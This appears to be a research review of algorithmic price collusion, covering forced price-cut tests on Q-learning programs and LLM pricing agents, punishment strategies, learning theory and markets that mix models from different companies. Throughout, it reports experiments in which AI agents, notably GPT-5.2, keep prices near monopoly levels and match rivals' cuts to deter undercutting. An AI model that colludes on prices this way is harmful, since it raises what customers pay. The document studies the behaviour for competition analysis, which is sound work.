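Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts on Q-learning programs in 2020, and Tran and Yu adapted the method to language models. The test has five steps:

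1. Let two agents play until their prices settle. Then copy the whole market, including the price record, both agents' notes and the random draws still to come.
2. In one copy, override one agent's price for a single round, for example by posting 1.62 when both have been charging 1.80. Leave the other copy alone.
3. Give the agents back control and run both copies for several more rounds. The rival's response is the difference between its prices in the two copies, as a share of the cut.
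4. Compare that response with the response of a seller that only maximises current profit.
5. Add up the deviator's discounted profit in each copy to see whether the cut paid.

The fourth step is needed because even a seller that isn't punishing its rival will partly match a price cut. The most profitable price in a single round is about 1.61 when the rival charges 1.80 and about 1.54 when the rival charges 1.62. A seller that always chose the most profitable single-round price would therefore lower its price by 43% of the rival's cut. Only a clearly larger reduction suggests punishment.

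For the fifth step, cutting the price from 1.80 to 1.62 raises the deviator's profit from 0.327 to 0.364. If the rival charges 1.62 in the next round, when the deviator is back at 1.80, the deviator earns 0.228 instead of 0.327. One round of exact matching therefore makes this cut unprofitable if the discount factor δ is at least 0.38.

Language models complicate this test because the same prompt can produce different prices. Tran and Yu gave both copies the same random seeds so that the models would return the same answers until the cut changed their prompts. When they ran two copies without a cut, the answers matched in 94 to 98% of calls for an open model on their own servers, but in only 23 to 45% for a model reached through OpenAI's interface. The lower match rate makes results noisier but does not bias them in either direction.

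They also checked that the test catches agents known to punish. They told a pair of Qwen3-8B agents to hold the monopoly price and to answer any price cut with one round at the competitive price. When they forced one agent to make the most profitable cut, its rival lowered its own price by 172% of the size of that cut, and the cut lost money. They also ran agents whose prompts said that only current profit counted. These agents have no reason to punish, so a similar response would suggest habit rather than punishment.

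### Q-learning programs after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. When the experimenters forced one program to undercut for a round, its rival's price dropped too, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the following rounds. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a reward-punishment scheme that the programs had learned by themselves. The pattern became the main reason for treating the high prices of learning programs as collusion rather than just bad pricing.

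Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs, trained for two million rounds each, and found the same pattern with learning switched off before testing. After one agent cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average from a level of about 1.78, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier prices. The cut raised the first agent's profit by 0.035 at first but reduced it by 0.208 afterwards, with later profit discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round. Overall, the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

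The next test was whether a more sophisticated deviation would earn more. Once learning stops, each program is a fixed table that turns the last two prices into the next one. Fifteen possible prices give 225 combinations, few enough to compute exactly the most profitable long-run plan against any given table. Switching to that plan would have raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning as much as they could against their partners, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

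The best plan gains a lot while a simple cut loses, possibly because some of the loss after a cut comes from the deviator's own later prices and not from the rival's response. After a forced cut, the deviator's table sets its prices again, and those prices may be poor because the situation rarely came up in training. A seller that planned ahead would choose its later prices to suit the rival's reaction, and might never return to the old price.

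Game theorists can check an equilibrium by testing single deviations. If no seller can gain by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it, no longer deviation can gain either. This holds only if the check covers every situation, including those that never arise in normal play. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium along the path they normally followed, and that programs gave up only 0.2% of profit there on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the procedure as testing single departures from that path. If so, both results can be right, because repeated deviation may pay even when no single departure does.

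Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one program in each pair to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits its rival. The rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Rivals react the same way to a price cut. The result confirms an earlier finding by Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin, and Tran and Yu also found it in their own Q-learning runs. In nine out of ten pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices, so the pair would have returned to those prices after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs have no rule whose function is to deter undercutting.

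Neither objection seems decisive. Grim trigger also responds to every departure from the agreed price, including increases, and Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies also lead back to the target price from every situation. The theorem doesn't require punishment to single out cheats, but it does require that no seller could earn more with a different plan, and nearly all of these pairs fail that requirement.

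In another test, the programs faced a scripted rival that played grim trigger and started at a high price. Within four rounds, 77% of them undercut it, and they never returned to high prices. But the programs had not trained against this rival, and an equilibrium only requires each program to respond well to its actual partner. The result is therefore better evidence of how narrowly the programs learned than of whether their original pairs colluded.

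### The case that the collusion is genuine

Calvano and colleagues had already defended their reading in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023). According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues call high prices spurious if they last only because the programs have not learned that deviating is profitable. This can happen when a program starts with estimates that are far too optimistic. They class the collusion in the 2020 experiment as genuine because the programs respond to price cuts and because the outcome depends on the discount factor, as it should if the prospect of future losses keeps prices up.

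Tran and Yu's runs support the second ground. Their forward-looking Q-learning programs responded to a price cut with one about 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money. Programs that counted only the current round's profit showed no clear response.

Both sides accept that a simple price cut is usually unprofitable. They mostly disagree about which deviations the punishment has to deter, and the folk theorem requires it to deter all of them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also retrained five pairs of agents until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the gain from the best deviation plan fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from only five pairs.

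In practice, a competing firm would not have the other program's table, so it could not compute the best plan. It might try a few simple price cuts, lose money on them and stop. Punishment could then help keep prices high even though the programs are not in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest calling this a self-confirming equilibrium. Mistaken beliefs survive because nobody tests them, as in the experience-based equilibrium that Yang describes for trading programs.

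More advanced learning programs may come closer to what the theorem describes. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied neural-network programs that can set any price within a range and can settle within about 50,000 rounds instead of roughly a million. In 36% of cases, learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable. Where punishment did not support the high prices, the gains from deviating were typically on the order of hundredths of a percent. Frick concludes that the prices in the successful cases are mutual best responses. Since the study tested only one-round deviations, a deviation lasting several rounds might still be profitable, as it was against the Q-learning programs.

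### Signs of punishment in prices and plans

Nobody can compute the best plan against an LLM agent in the same way, because a prompt that lists 100 rounds of prices has far too many possible versions. Experimenters can only force particular price cuts or look for indirect signs of punishment. Fish and colleagues looked for two such signs in their GPT-4 experiments.

In the first test, which is statistical, Fish and colleagues used rounds 101 to 300 to estimate how an agent's price depended on its own price and its rival's price in the previous round. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next round was about 0.010 lower. With the undercutting prompt, it was 0.002 lower. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, so these small adjustments faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with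 reward and punishment, and note that agents responded more strongly to their rival's price under the profit prompt, which also led to higher prices.

A response of that size would be a weak deterrent. In the example market, if a seller cut its price from 1.80 to 1.62 for one round and its rival reacted as the profit-prompt estimates imply, the seller would gain 0.037 from the cut and later lose about 0.017, at a δ of 0.95. However, the estimates average over many small price changes, so a sharp response to an occasional large cut might not show up in them.

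The estimates can also be positive without punishment, because two sellers that only ever make their best replies will follow each other's prices too. Tran and Yu ran the same regression on agents using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. When they told the agents to care only about current profit, the estimate was 0.21, about twice GPT-4's 0.10. When they set the model to reason at length about long-run profit, the estimate was 0.11, close to GPT-4's. But when they forced a 10% price cut on one of these long-run agents, the rival followed it by only 5%, with a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

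For the second sign, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for sentences about price wars. They found 239 among 88,419 sentences, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they rewound each of their 42 main runs to a point in rounds 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. The effect was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt, perhaps because agents with the profit prompt were already trying to avoid price wars.

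Erasing an agent's notes could by itself change its price, but that effect cannot explain the whole result. When Fish and colleagues inserted sentences about undercutting in the same way, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of an agent's plan does affect its price.

This is good evidence that worry about price wars keeps prices up a little, but it doesn't show that a price cut would start one. An agent may avoid cutting its price because it expects a rival to retaliate, even if the rival would do nothing. Two agents with this mistaken belief could both keep their prices high. The trials also took place in the first rounds of each run, before prices had settled, so they show how the agents arrive at a price but not how they defend it.

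### Forced cuts on prompted agents

Tran and Yu tested how LLM agents with instructions but no special training in pricing responded when the other seller was forced to cut its price. Of the six open models they ran with their own short prompt, only Qwen3-32B lowered its price by more than a best reply would. It lowered its price by 51% of the cut, and by 48% when the prompt said that only current profit counted, so the response looks like a habit of staying near the other seller's price rather than punishment.

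They then used the profit prompt of Fish and colleagues. The table shows what happened one round after they forced a 10% cut.

| Agents | Rival's response, as a share of the cut | Share that a best reply would follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 101% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, told that only current profit counts | 45% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-20b, told that only current profit counts | 21% | 40% |

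GPT-5.2 stands out because it matched price cuts in full when its prompt asked for long-run profit, but roughly played a best reply when its prompt asked for current profit. There were only eight runs with three cuts each, and cuts within a run are not independent. Even if each run counts as a single observation, the response under the long-run prompt stays above 77% of the cut, about twice the best-reply share.

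Across all eight runs, the price cuts lowered the deviator's profit on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Tran and Yu therefore rebuilt the two runs that had settled at cartel-like prices, about 1.81 and 1.87, and forced six more cuts in each. The rival again matched the cuts in full, and the deviator's profit fell by an average of about 0.06 and 0.09 per potential customer, respectively.

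Tran and Yu also rebuilt the 1.81 run with the same price record and written plans, but with an instruction to maximise only current profit. The rival then followed cuts by 40%, about what a best reply requires. The cuts still lost about as much money as before, because the deviator's own later prices had changed too. A loss after a cut is therefore not enough to show punishment at these prices, so they base their verdict on the size of the response.

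Matching is a simple enough rule that we can check by hand whether some longer plans, of the kind that beat the Q-learning programs, would also beat it. Suppose a rival matches any cut from 1.80 one round late and then returns to 1.80. A seller that alternated between 1.62 and 1.80 would earn an average of 0.296 a round, less than the 0.327 from staying at 1.80. If both stayed at 1.62, the seller would earn 0.279 a round. GPT-5.2 may not always follow such a simple rule, but if it does, a patient rival has good reason not to undercut it.

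This is the clearest evidence so far that an untrained LLM pricing agent can do what the folk theorem requires, but it comes from one model, GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu did not test frontier models from other companies. gpt-oss-20b did not match price cuts even at the same reasoning setting, so long reasoning alone does not explain GPT-5.2's behaviour.

### Why talk of price wars is weak evidence

GPT-5.2 also writes about punishment. Nine of its 16 final plans contained a rule for meeting a rival's lower price, such as "match the cut immediately next round". It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, compared with 2% when only current profit counted. What it writes therefore seems consistent with how it behaves.

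Other models mention punishment but do not carry it out. Qwen3-8B, when allowed to reason before answering, mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15% of its responses, and Mistral-7B did so in 9%. After a forced price cut, neither lowered its own price by more than a best reply would. Qwen3-8B still mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 10% of responses when its prompt said that future profit did not count, although an agent that ignores future profit has no reason to fear a price war. A search of these agents' notes for signs of collusion would have flagged several models that do not punish.

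The rebuilt GPT-5.2 run is more informative because Tran and Yu gave the agents the same plans in both versions. The plans included an instruction to match price cuts, but the agents followed it only when the prompt asked for long-run profit. An agent's notes can therefore contain a rule to punish that the agent doesn't follow when it sets prices.

This is consistent with the experiment by Fish and colleagues, who inserted sentences into agents' plans and showed that a plan can influence the next price, by about 0.04 on average. To infer collusion from a plan, one would also need to know that the agent would carry out a threat in a situation it has not met, which a note written while prices are stable cannot show.

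### What agents learn from their training rivals

The two kinds of agent that charge 2.00 come from a different set of experiments, in which Tran and Yu trained small models by reinforcement learning. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, and each training episode lasted 16 rounds. Training credited each price with the profit that followed it, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round. This credit could include the price's effect on the rival's later behaviour, which an agent needs to learn to punish. Tran and Yu varied only the rival.

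When its rival was a copy of itself, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50 regardless of the other seller's price. Forcing the model to cut its price by 10% had no effect on the copy's price. The pair's price of 1.50 was already close to the competitive price, so the sellers had little extra profit to protect by punishing price cuts.

The second rival played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the agent had charged in the previous round. Against this rival, undercutting wins customers for one round, but the rival matches the lower price in the next. The model learned to keep its price high, and in all three training runs, two copies of the trained model playing each other both charged 2.00. But neither copy responded when the other cut its price. The model had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, because a tit-for-tat rival does not cut its price first.

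The third rival charged the monopoly price, but from the third round on it cheated in about half of all rounds by pricing 10 to 25% lower. The model could have stopped the cheating for ten rounds by starting a costly price war, with a price well below both the competitive level and the cheating price. It instead learned to copy the cheating price one round later, which was immediately profitable because the rival had by then returned to the monopoly price.

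| Rival in training | Price that two copies charge | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0% | −0.02 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0% | +0.09 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 100% | −0.04 |

The table shows the first training run of each kind, with profit per potential customer summed over nine rounds. We ran the cheater training nine times. In four runs, the copies kept a high price and a 10% cut reduced the cutter's profit, though only slightly in two. In three, the copies kept a high price and matched cuts, but cutting still raised the cutter's profit. In the other two, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of runs that enforce high prices could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

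Even the successful pairs enforce their price only weakly. A seller that cuts its price from 2.00 to 1.80 gains 0.088, then loses 0.097 if its rival matches the cut in the next round, so a single round of matching deters the cut only if δ is above 0.91. Smaller cuts are profitable even when the rival matches them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both sellers earn more slightly below it. These pairs are therefore not in equilibrium, although a large cut would be unprofitable.

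The count of four in nine also depends on how many rounds the experimenters observed. When both copies repeat each other's last price, a cut can pass back and forth between them, so they take turns being the cheaper seller. Over nine rounds, the copy that cut its price first is cheaper five times, and the cut gains it about 0.045. If the alternation continued forever, the same cut would lose it about 0.040 at a δ of 0.95. Some pairs that failed the test over nine rounds might therefore pass a longer one.

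The model probably didn't learn to punish cheating with a price war because it rarely tried one. Each run contained roughly 40,000 responses to a cheating price, only 5 to 23 of which were price wars. Q-learning programs, which try every price during training, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience. Tran and Yu calculate that answering each cheat with a price war would have earned the model about 5% more than matching did. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does, so it may not teach a punishment that the model rarely tries, even a profitable one.

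### Punishments that a single cut can miss

To check this explanation, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a cheating price with a price war during training. The model then learned to respond this way itself. In four runs, price wars made up 30 to 58% of its own responses to cheating prices by the end of training.

A deviation test can miss punishment that agents carry out only in certain situations. Two copies of the agent from the first run settled at 2.00, where they matched a 10% cut for only one round, and the cut was profitable. That test alone suggests that they do not enforce their price. But after both sellers had been held at the monopoly price for a while, a forced 20% cut started a price war that cost the deviator nearly four rounds of competitive profit. In training, the cheater had always cut from the monopoly price, and the price war had come to depend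 on that starting price. In another run, it depended on the round number in the prompt, so the same cut started a war in round 3 but not in round 51.

Only one of the four runs produced copies that fought the price war at the price where they had settled. To find out what an agent will do, an experimenter has to force cuts of several sizes, from several starting prices, both early and late. A one-round cut also won't detect an agent that punishes only when low prices continue. Waiting this way would be sensible under noisy monitoring, and people in laboratory experiments do it.

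Noise causes problems even for agents explicitly told to punish. Tran and Yu studied a trading market like the one in Dou and colleagues' work, where cautious trading corresponds to keeping prices high and uninformed traders' random orders add noise. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B traders to keep to an agreed level of trading and punish any breach. When the traders could see each other's orders, they responded clearly to a forced breach.

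Other traders saw only the total of all orders. They were instructed to punish whenever the total exceeded the agreed amount by more than one standard deviation of the random orders. When both traders comply, this happens by chance in about 16% of rounds. A real breach of the most profitable size raises the rate to roughly a third. Each punishment also adds to the next round's total and can trigger another. Even without a forced breach, these traders ended up trading almost 40% more aggressively than agreed. Their response to a real breach was about a sixth as strong as with visible orders, too weak to distinguish from zero.

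Green and Porter's firms face the same difficulty, but in theory they can still collude if they choose the trigger and the length of the price war well. The experimenters gave these traders a fixed rule, so their failure does not show that LLM agents could never find a better one. The failure does affect how to test for punishment in such a market, because a test with only a few forced price cuts could easily miss a seller that punishes on noisy evidence.

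## Whether agents developed apart would coordinate

The agents that punished price cuts in these tests had training or design in common. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues had trained together, and the two GPT-5.2 sellers ran the same model with the same prompt. Agents that two firms buy separately have neither advantage. Each would have to infer from past prices what kind of rival it faces, and both would have to arrive at compatible ideas about which price to keep and how to respond to a cut.

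### What learning can settle

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied rational players who learn to predict each other in a repeated game. Each player starts with beliefs about the strategies its rival might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs give some weight to the rival's actual strategy, a condition known as the grain of truth, the players' predictions become accurate and they come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

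The proof does not pick out one equilibrium. In the example market with only two permitted prices, 1.92 and 1.47, and a δ of 0.9, each seller believes that its rival either plays grim trigger or always charges 1.47. As calculated earlier, the high price is worth trying if the chance of grim trigger is above about 9%. If both sellers start with a belief of 20%, both charge 1.92 in the first round, each concludes that the other plays grim trigger, and the price stays at 1.92. If both start at 5%, both charge 1.47, each concludes that the other always will, and the price stays at 1.47. Both pairs learn the truth about their rivals, but their prices differ because their initial beliefs did, and an LLM agent gets those beliefs from its training and its prompt.

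The grain-of-truth condition is also harder to satisfy than it looks. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that learning and optimising can conflict. If a seller allows for a broad set of rival strategies, its best response is often a strategy outside that set. A rival that reasons in the same way will then use a strategy that the first seller had ruled out. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs a class of strategies that avoids this problem. The class contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs about the class. A computer can approximate these best responses to any desired accuracy but cannot determine how close the approximation is, so the result is more a proof of possibility than a design for a pricing agent.

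Thomas Norman published a less demanding solution in 2022, which requires players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends it to LLM agents, which do not reliably choose the best action given their beliefs. In Kang's model, an agent draws one hypothesis about its rival at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and plays a best response to it. As evidence accumulates, the draws concentrate on accurate hypotheses. Kang proves that these agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game without any special training.

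The proof has several assumptions:

- The agents update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, and those beliefs contain a grain of truth.
- Every agent sees all past actions.
- The agents know the payoffs. An extension lets them learn the payoffs from their own noisy profits.
- At least one player can guarantee itself its minmax or more by committing to an action and letting the others reply as well as they can. The example market passes easily, because a seller that commits to 1.64 earns 0.237 and its minmax is 0.069.

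Kang also considers simpler agents that predict only the rival's next action and respond to it. They end up near a single-round equilibrium, which is a price of 1.47 in the example market. Keppo and colleagues told some agents to ignore the future, and the DeepSeek agents given this instruction settled there. The GPT-5-mini agents given the same instruction charged far less and gave up most of their profit, so at least one commercial model does not learn to respond well even in this limited sense. Kang's simulations fit the theory, but they pair a Qwen model with a copy of itself, so they do not test agents from different developers.

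Even full convergence would not show that the agents punish price cuts. Two sellers might keep their prices at 1.80 in a self-confirming equilibrium, like the one suggested for the Q-learning programs, because each wrongly expects a cut to start a price war and so never tests that belief. With two sellers, the resulting prices match those of a true Nash equilibrium in which each seller actually has the strategy its rival fears. Kalai and Lehrer's learners could therefore reach the folk theorem's prices even if neither would punish a cut. One experimental cut might end the arrangement, so it survives only if both agents stop experimenting.

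### Learning rules with weak and strong guarantees

Many simpler programs do not model their rivals' behavior. They track which prices have been profitable, and theorists classify them by regret, the extra profit a program could have earned with hindsight if its rivals' prices had been the same. External regret compares the program's actual profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Swap regret is stricter because it considers each price the program used and measures how much more the program would have earned by replacing that price with another wherever it occurred. A no-regret program is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero.

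With identical products, the difference decides whether high prices can last. Suppose two sellers have no costs, customers pay at most 1, and the cheaper seller serves everyone. The sellers always charge the same price and split the customers, but the price varies from round to round. It is 1 in 37% of rounds and lower in the others, and the chance that it exceeds any level x is 0.37/x. The average price is then 0.74, and each seller earns 0.37 a round on average. A seller that instead charged a fixed price x would win every customer whenever the shared price was above x, so it would earn x times 0.37/x, which is also 0.37. No fixed price would earn more than the sellers already do, so neither has external regret, even though the average price is nearly three quarters of the maximum.

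Both have high swap regret, however. Whenever a seller charged 1, it could have charged slightly less and nearly doubled its profit for that round. A program without swap regret must therefore stop charging 1, because it sells at that price only when its rival also charges 1. The same argument then applies to the next highest price, and so on down to about one step above cost. Bichler and colleagues formalize this argument and show that each seller can earn no more than the margin of a single price step.

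A weak guarantee allows high prices but doesn't make them likely. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) cites a proof that a common family of learners without external regret converges to competitive prices. But convergence can be very slow. When Bichler and colleagues ran such programs against one another, pairs that could calculate what every other price would have earned settled near cost within 10,000 periods, or about 14 months at one price an hour. Markets of programs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods, or about 68 years at the same rate. LLM agents have no guarantee of either kind.

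Programs can also drift to high prices by experimenting at the same time. In the example market, a seller that tries 1.92 while its rival charges 1.47 earns 0.118, less than the 0.223 each earns when both charge 1.47, so the high price looks worse. If both happen to try 1.92 in the same rounds, each earns 0.337 and records the high price as the better one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe work by Banchio and Mantegazza on this effect, called spontaneous coupling. The programs' estimates err in the same direction because each program's results depend on what the other was charging at the time. Neither program has to threaten the other, or even be able to respond to a price cut.

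### Pairing programs that have never met

If an agent has learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, the strategy should still work against a new rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this on their 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learning programs. They switched learning off and made 2,000 random matches between programs from different training runs. The programs had charged about 1.78 on average with their original partners, 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but charged about 1.53, or 13% of the way, when matched with programs from other runs.

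Programs matched with new rivals did just as badly, at 14%, when their original pairs had settled on the same price, so being used to different prices does not explain the failure. A program experiments at random less often as training proceeds, so it increasingly sees only the situations that it and its partner usually create. Most of its table keeps early, unreliable estimates. A new rival soon creates a situation that the program has hardly practised, and its response there is close to arbitrary.

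Calvano and colleagues had already paired their pricing programs with new partners in 2020, but let them keep learning. The extra profit from high prices fell from 85% of the monopoly gain to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds as the new partners adapted to each other. Firms that reprice hourly would earn poor profits for a few years, and would probably notice and replace the software in that time.

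According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, Eschenbaum and co-authors also turned learning off and matched programs with new opponents. Prices returned to the competitive level on average, which the researchers attribute to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to one opponent. When they limited each program's memory to its own last price, prices stayed high with new opponents.

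The folk theorem does not explain that second finding, though the finding looks bad for competition. A trained program whose only input is its own last price will set the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does, so it cannot detect or punish a price cut. Its price stays high when it is paired with a new rival because the rival has no influence on it, and any rival that was still learning could undercut it indefinitely.

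LLM agents adapt to a rival by reading the price record, not through this kind of joint training, so the closest equivalent of rematching would be to replace one agent mid-run. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that LLM studies usually keep the same participants throughout a run. Once two agents had settled at a steady price of 1.80, an experimenter could replace one and give the new agent either the old price record or an empty one. If the price held only with the old record, the agents would be relying on a shared history, which separately launched products do not have.

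### LLM agents against other programs

Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs in pairs until their behaviour was stable, then matched one with a patient DeepSeek agent for 1,000 rounds. The Q-learning program kept its table fixed in one version and went on learning in the other. Neither pairing met the convergence rule. By the last round, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 against the fixed program (2% above the competitive price) and 1.58 against the learning one (8% above). Two DeepSeek agents paired with each other had settled at 1.80.

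In the runs Keppo and colleagues describe, the LLM held its price at around 1.59 and wrote that it wanted to encourage stability. The fixed program still jumped between prices, and the LLM eventually followed it down to 1.51. Keppo and colleagues conclude that Q-learning programs cannot interpret the signals LLM agents send, and suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm.

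The rematching results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that trained Q-learning programs charge any new rival roughly the same price. They charge about 1.53 against Q-learning programs they did not train with, and 1.51 against an LLM. The fixed program may have failed to coordinate because it was overfitted, and a different kind of algorithm that was not overfitted might have done better. For the program that kept learning, 1,000 rounds is far too short a test, because the rematched programs of Calvano and colleagues needed tens of thousands to recover.

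A very simple algorithm can raise prices. In the identical-products market, Bichler and colleagues paired an LLM agent, which read the raw price record, with an algorithm that raised its price one step after any round with sales and lowered it one step after any round without. From the third round on, the LLM matched the algorithm's price exactly. Because this split the customers between them, the algorithm made sales each round and kept raising its price. By round 21 both had reached the maximum price, where they stayed.

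Another opponent, a learning program called coin betting, used the LLM's visible prices to calculate what each of its own prices would have earned. It stayed a step or two below the LLM and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds the LLM abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19, compared with a cost of 0.10 and a maximum of 0.36. These results come from single runs. In a replicated test, LLM agents that read summaries took 71 to 72% of the profits against four standard learning programs over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting the programs while they were still experimenting. So pairing an LLM with a different kind of program can lead to high prices, low prices or one side taking most of the profits, depending on how the other program responds.

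### Markets that mix language models

Keppo and colleagues also paired their 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version. The two settled at a price of 1.78, almost as high as two copies of the larger model, but took 458 rounds instead of 195. In one run, the larger model held its price at about 1.82 early on, while the smaller one tried different prices and gradually came to follow it. Once the smaller model had settled at around 1.80, the larger one moved to 1.75. At those prices, the larger model earned about 0.343 a round and the smaller one 0.300.

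This result shows that two agents can coordinate without being equally capable. It is weaker evidence on whether agents developed separately would coordinate, because both models belong to the same family and learned their reasoning from the same larger DeepSeek model.

Lee's four-seller market is a much better test because its models come from four companies. Lee used the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning at the lowest available setting. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and some had all four models. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The "average of separate markets" column gives the profit index expected if mixing models made no difference.

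| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Average of separate markets | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
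| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Models from different companies can arrive at high prices together. Gemini and Claude settled close to the monopoly price in every run, and made more profit than either model did with copies of itself. The profit index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across unmixed ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The drop in the market with one of each model is better supported, and half of those runs ended near the competitive price. The effects for particular pairs are less certain, since none remains significant after Lee corrects for testing seven combinations.

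Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which sellers choose quantities instead of prices. It paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

How the models reached these prices matters more for the folk theorem than the prices themselves. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stayed at the level they had reached, so markets with Gemini, which opened highest, usually ended high too. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00 throughout. Each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit at that price, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

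Sellers showed little sign of punishing undercutting once prices had settled. After period 30, Gemini sellers that were newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. The incentive to undercut was large, since a seller that dropped to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Lee did not force any price cuts, and most of the undercuts in the data may have been small, so a large one might have provoked a stronger response. On this evidence, though, prices in the mixed markets stayed high mainly because the agents stopped adjusting them.

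Sellers that did undercut slightly went unpunished. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and DeepSeek earned considerably more. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek out-earned Claude, Claude out-earned Gemini, and all three out-earned GPT. Gemini, which did the most to raise prices, therefore earned the least of the three models that could keep them high. A firm that compared its results with its rivals' might switch models, but the experiment's 200 periods did not allow for that.

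GPT-5 nano, run with minimal reasoning, had the opposite effect on stability. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep nearly every market from settling, because they moved a little towards their rivals' prices each period and the rivals reacted. GPT-5.2 is much more capable and matched price cuts in full when it reasoned at length, so a market that mixed it with its strongest competitors could look quite different.

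### Markets with a human seller

Some firms will keep setting prices by hand. Collina and colleagues ask what happens in a market of AI agents when a person replaces one of them. In their model, sellers have no costs and offer identical products, and customers pay at most 1. The AI agents start in an equilibrium of the repeated game, where the price may be very high. The person then uses a strategy with no external regret, while the other agents keep their original strategies.

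One such seller can lower the price a lot if there are many sellers. Suppose N agents had been sharing the profits equally, so that each earned at most 1/N per round.

1. The person cannot earn more than 1/N, because the agent would then have been better off doing the same and its strategy would not have been a best response.
2. A person without regret earns at least as much as any fixed price would have earned. So no fixed price x can have earned more than 1/N either.
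3. A fixed price of x wins all the customers whenever the rivals' lowest price is above x. That can therefore happen in at most 1/(Nx) of rounds.
4. Averaging over all values of x limits the market price to (1 + ln N)/N.

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five and 0.33 with ten. In a market of two, replacing one agent with a person may not make much difference. The limit is 0.74 if two people take over, as in the earlier example of two sellers without external regret, and 0.20 if four do.

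The result depends on the other agents not adapting. Collina and colleagues show that the price can stay high with any number of sellers if the agents can recognise which sellers are human and change their strategies in response. An LLM agent that rereads the price record every period might be able to do this. People are also not always as competitive as the model assumes, as the laboratory experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas showed.

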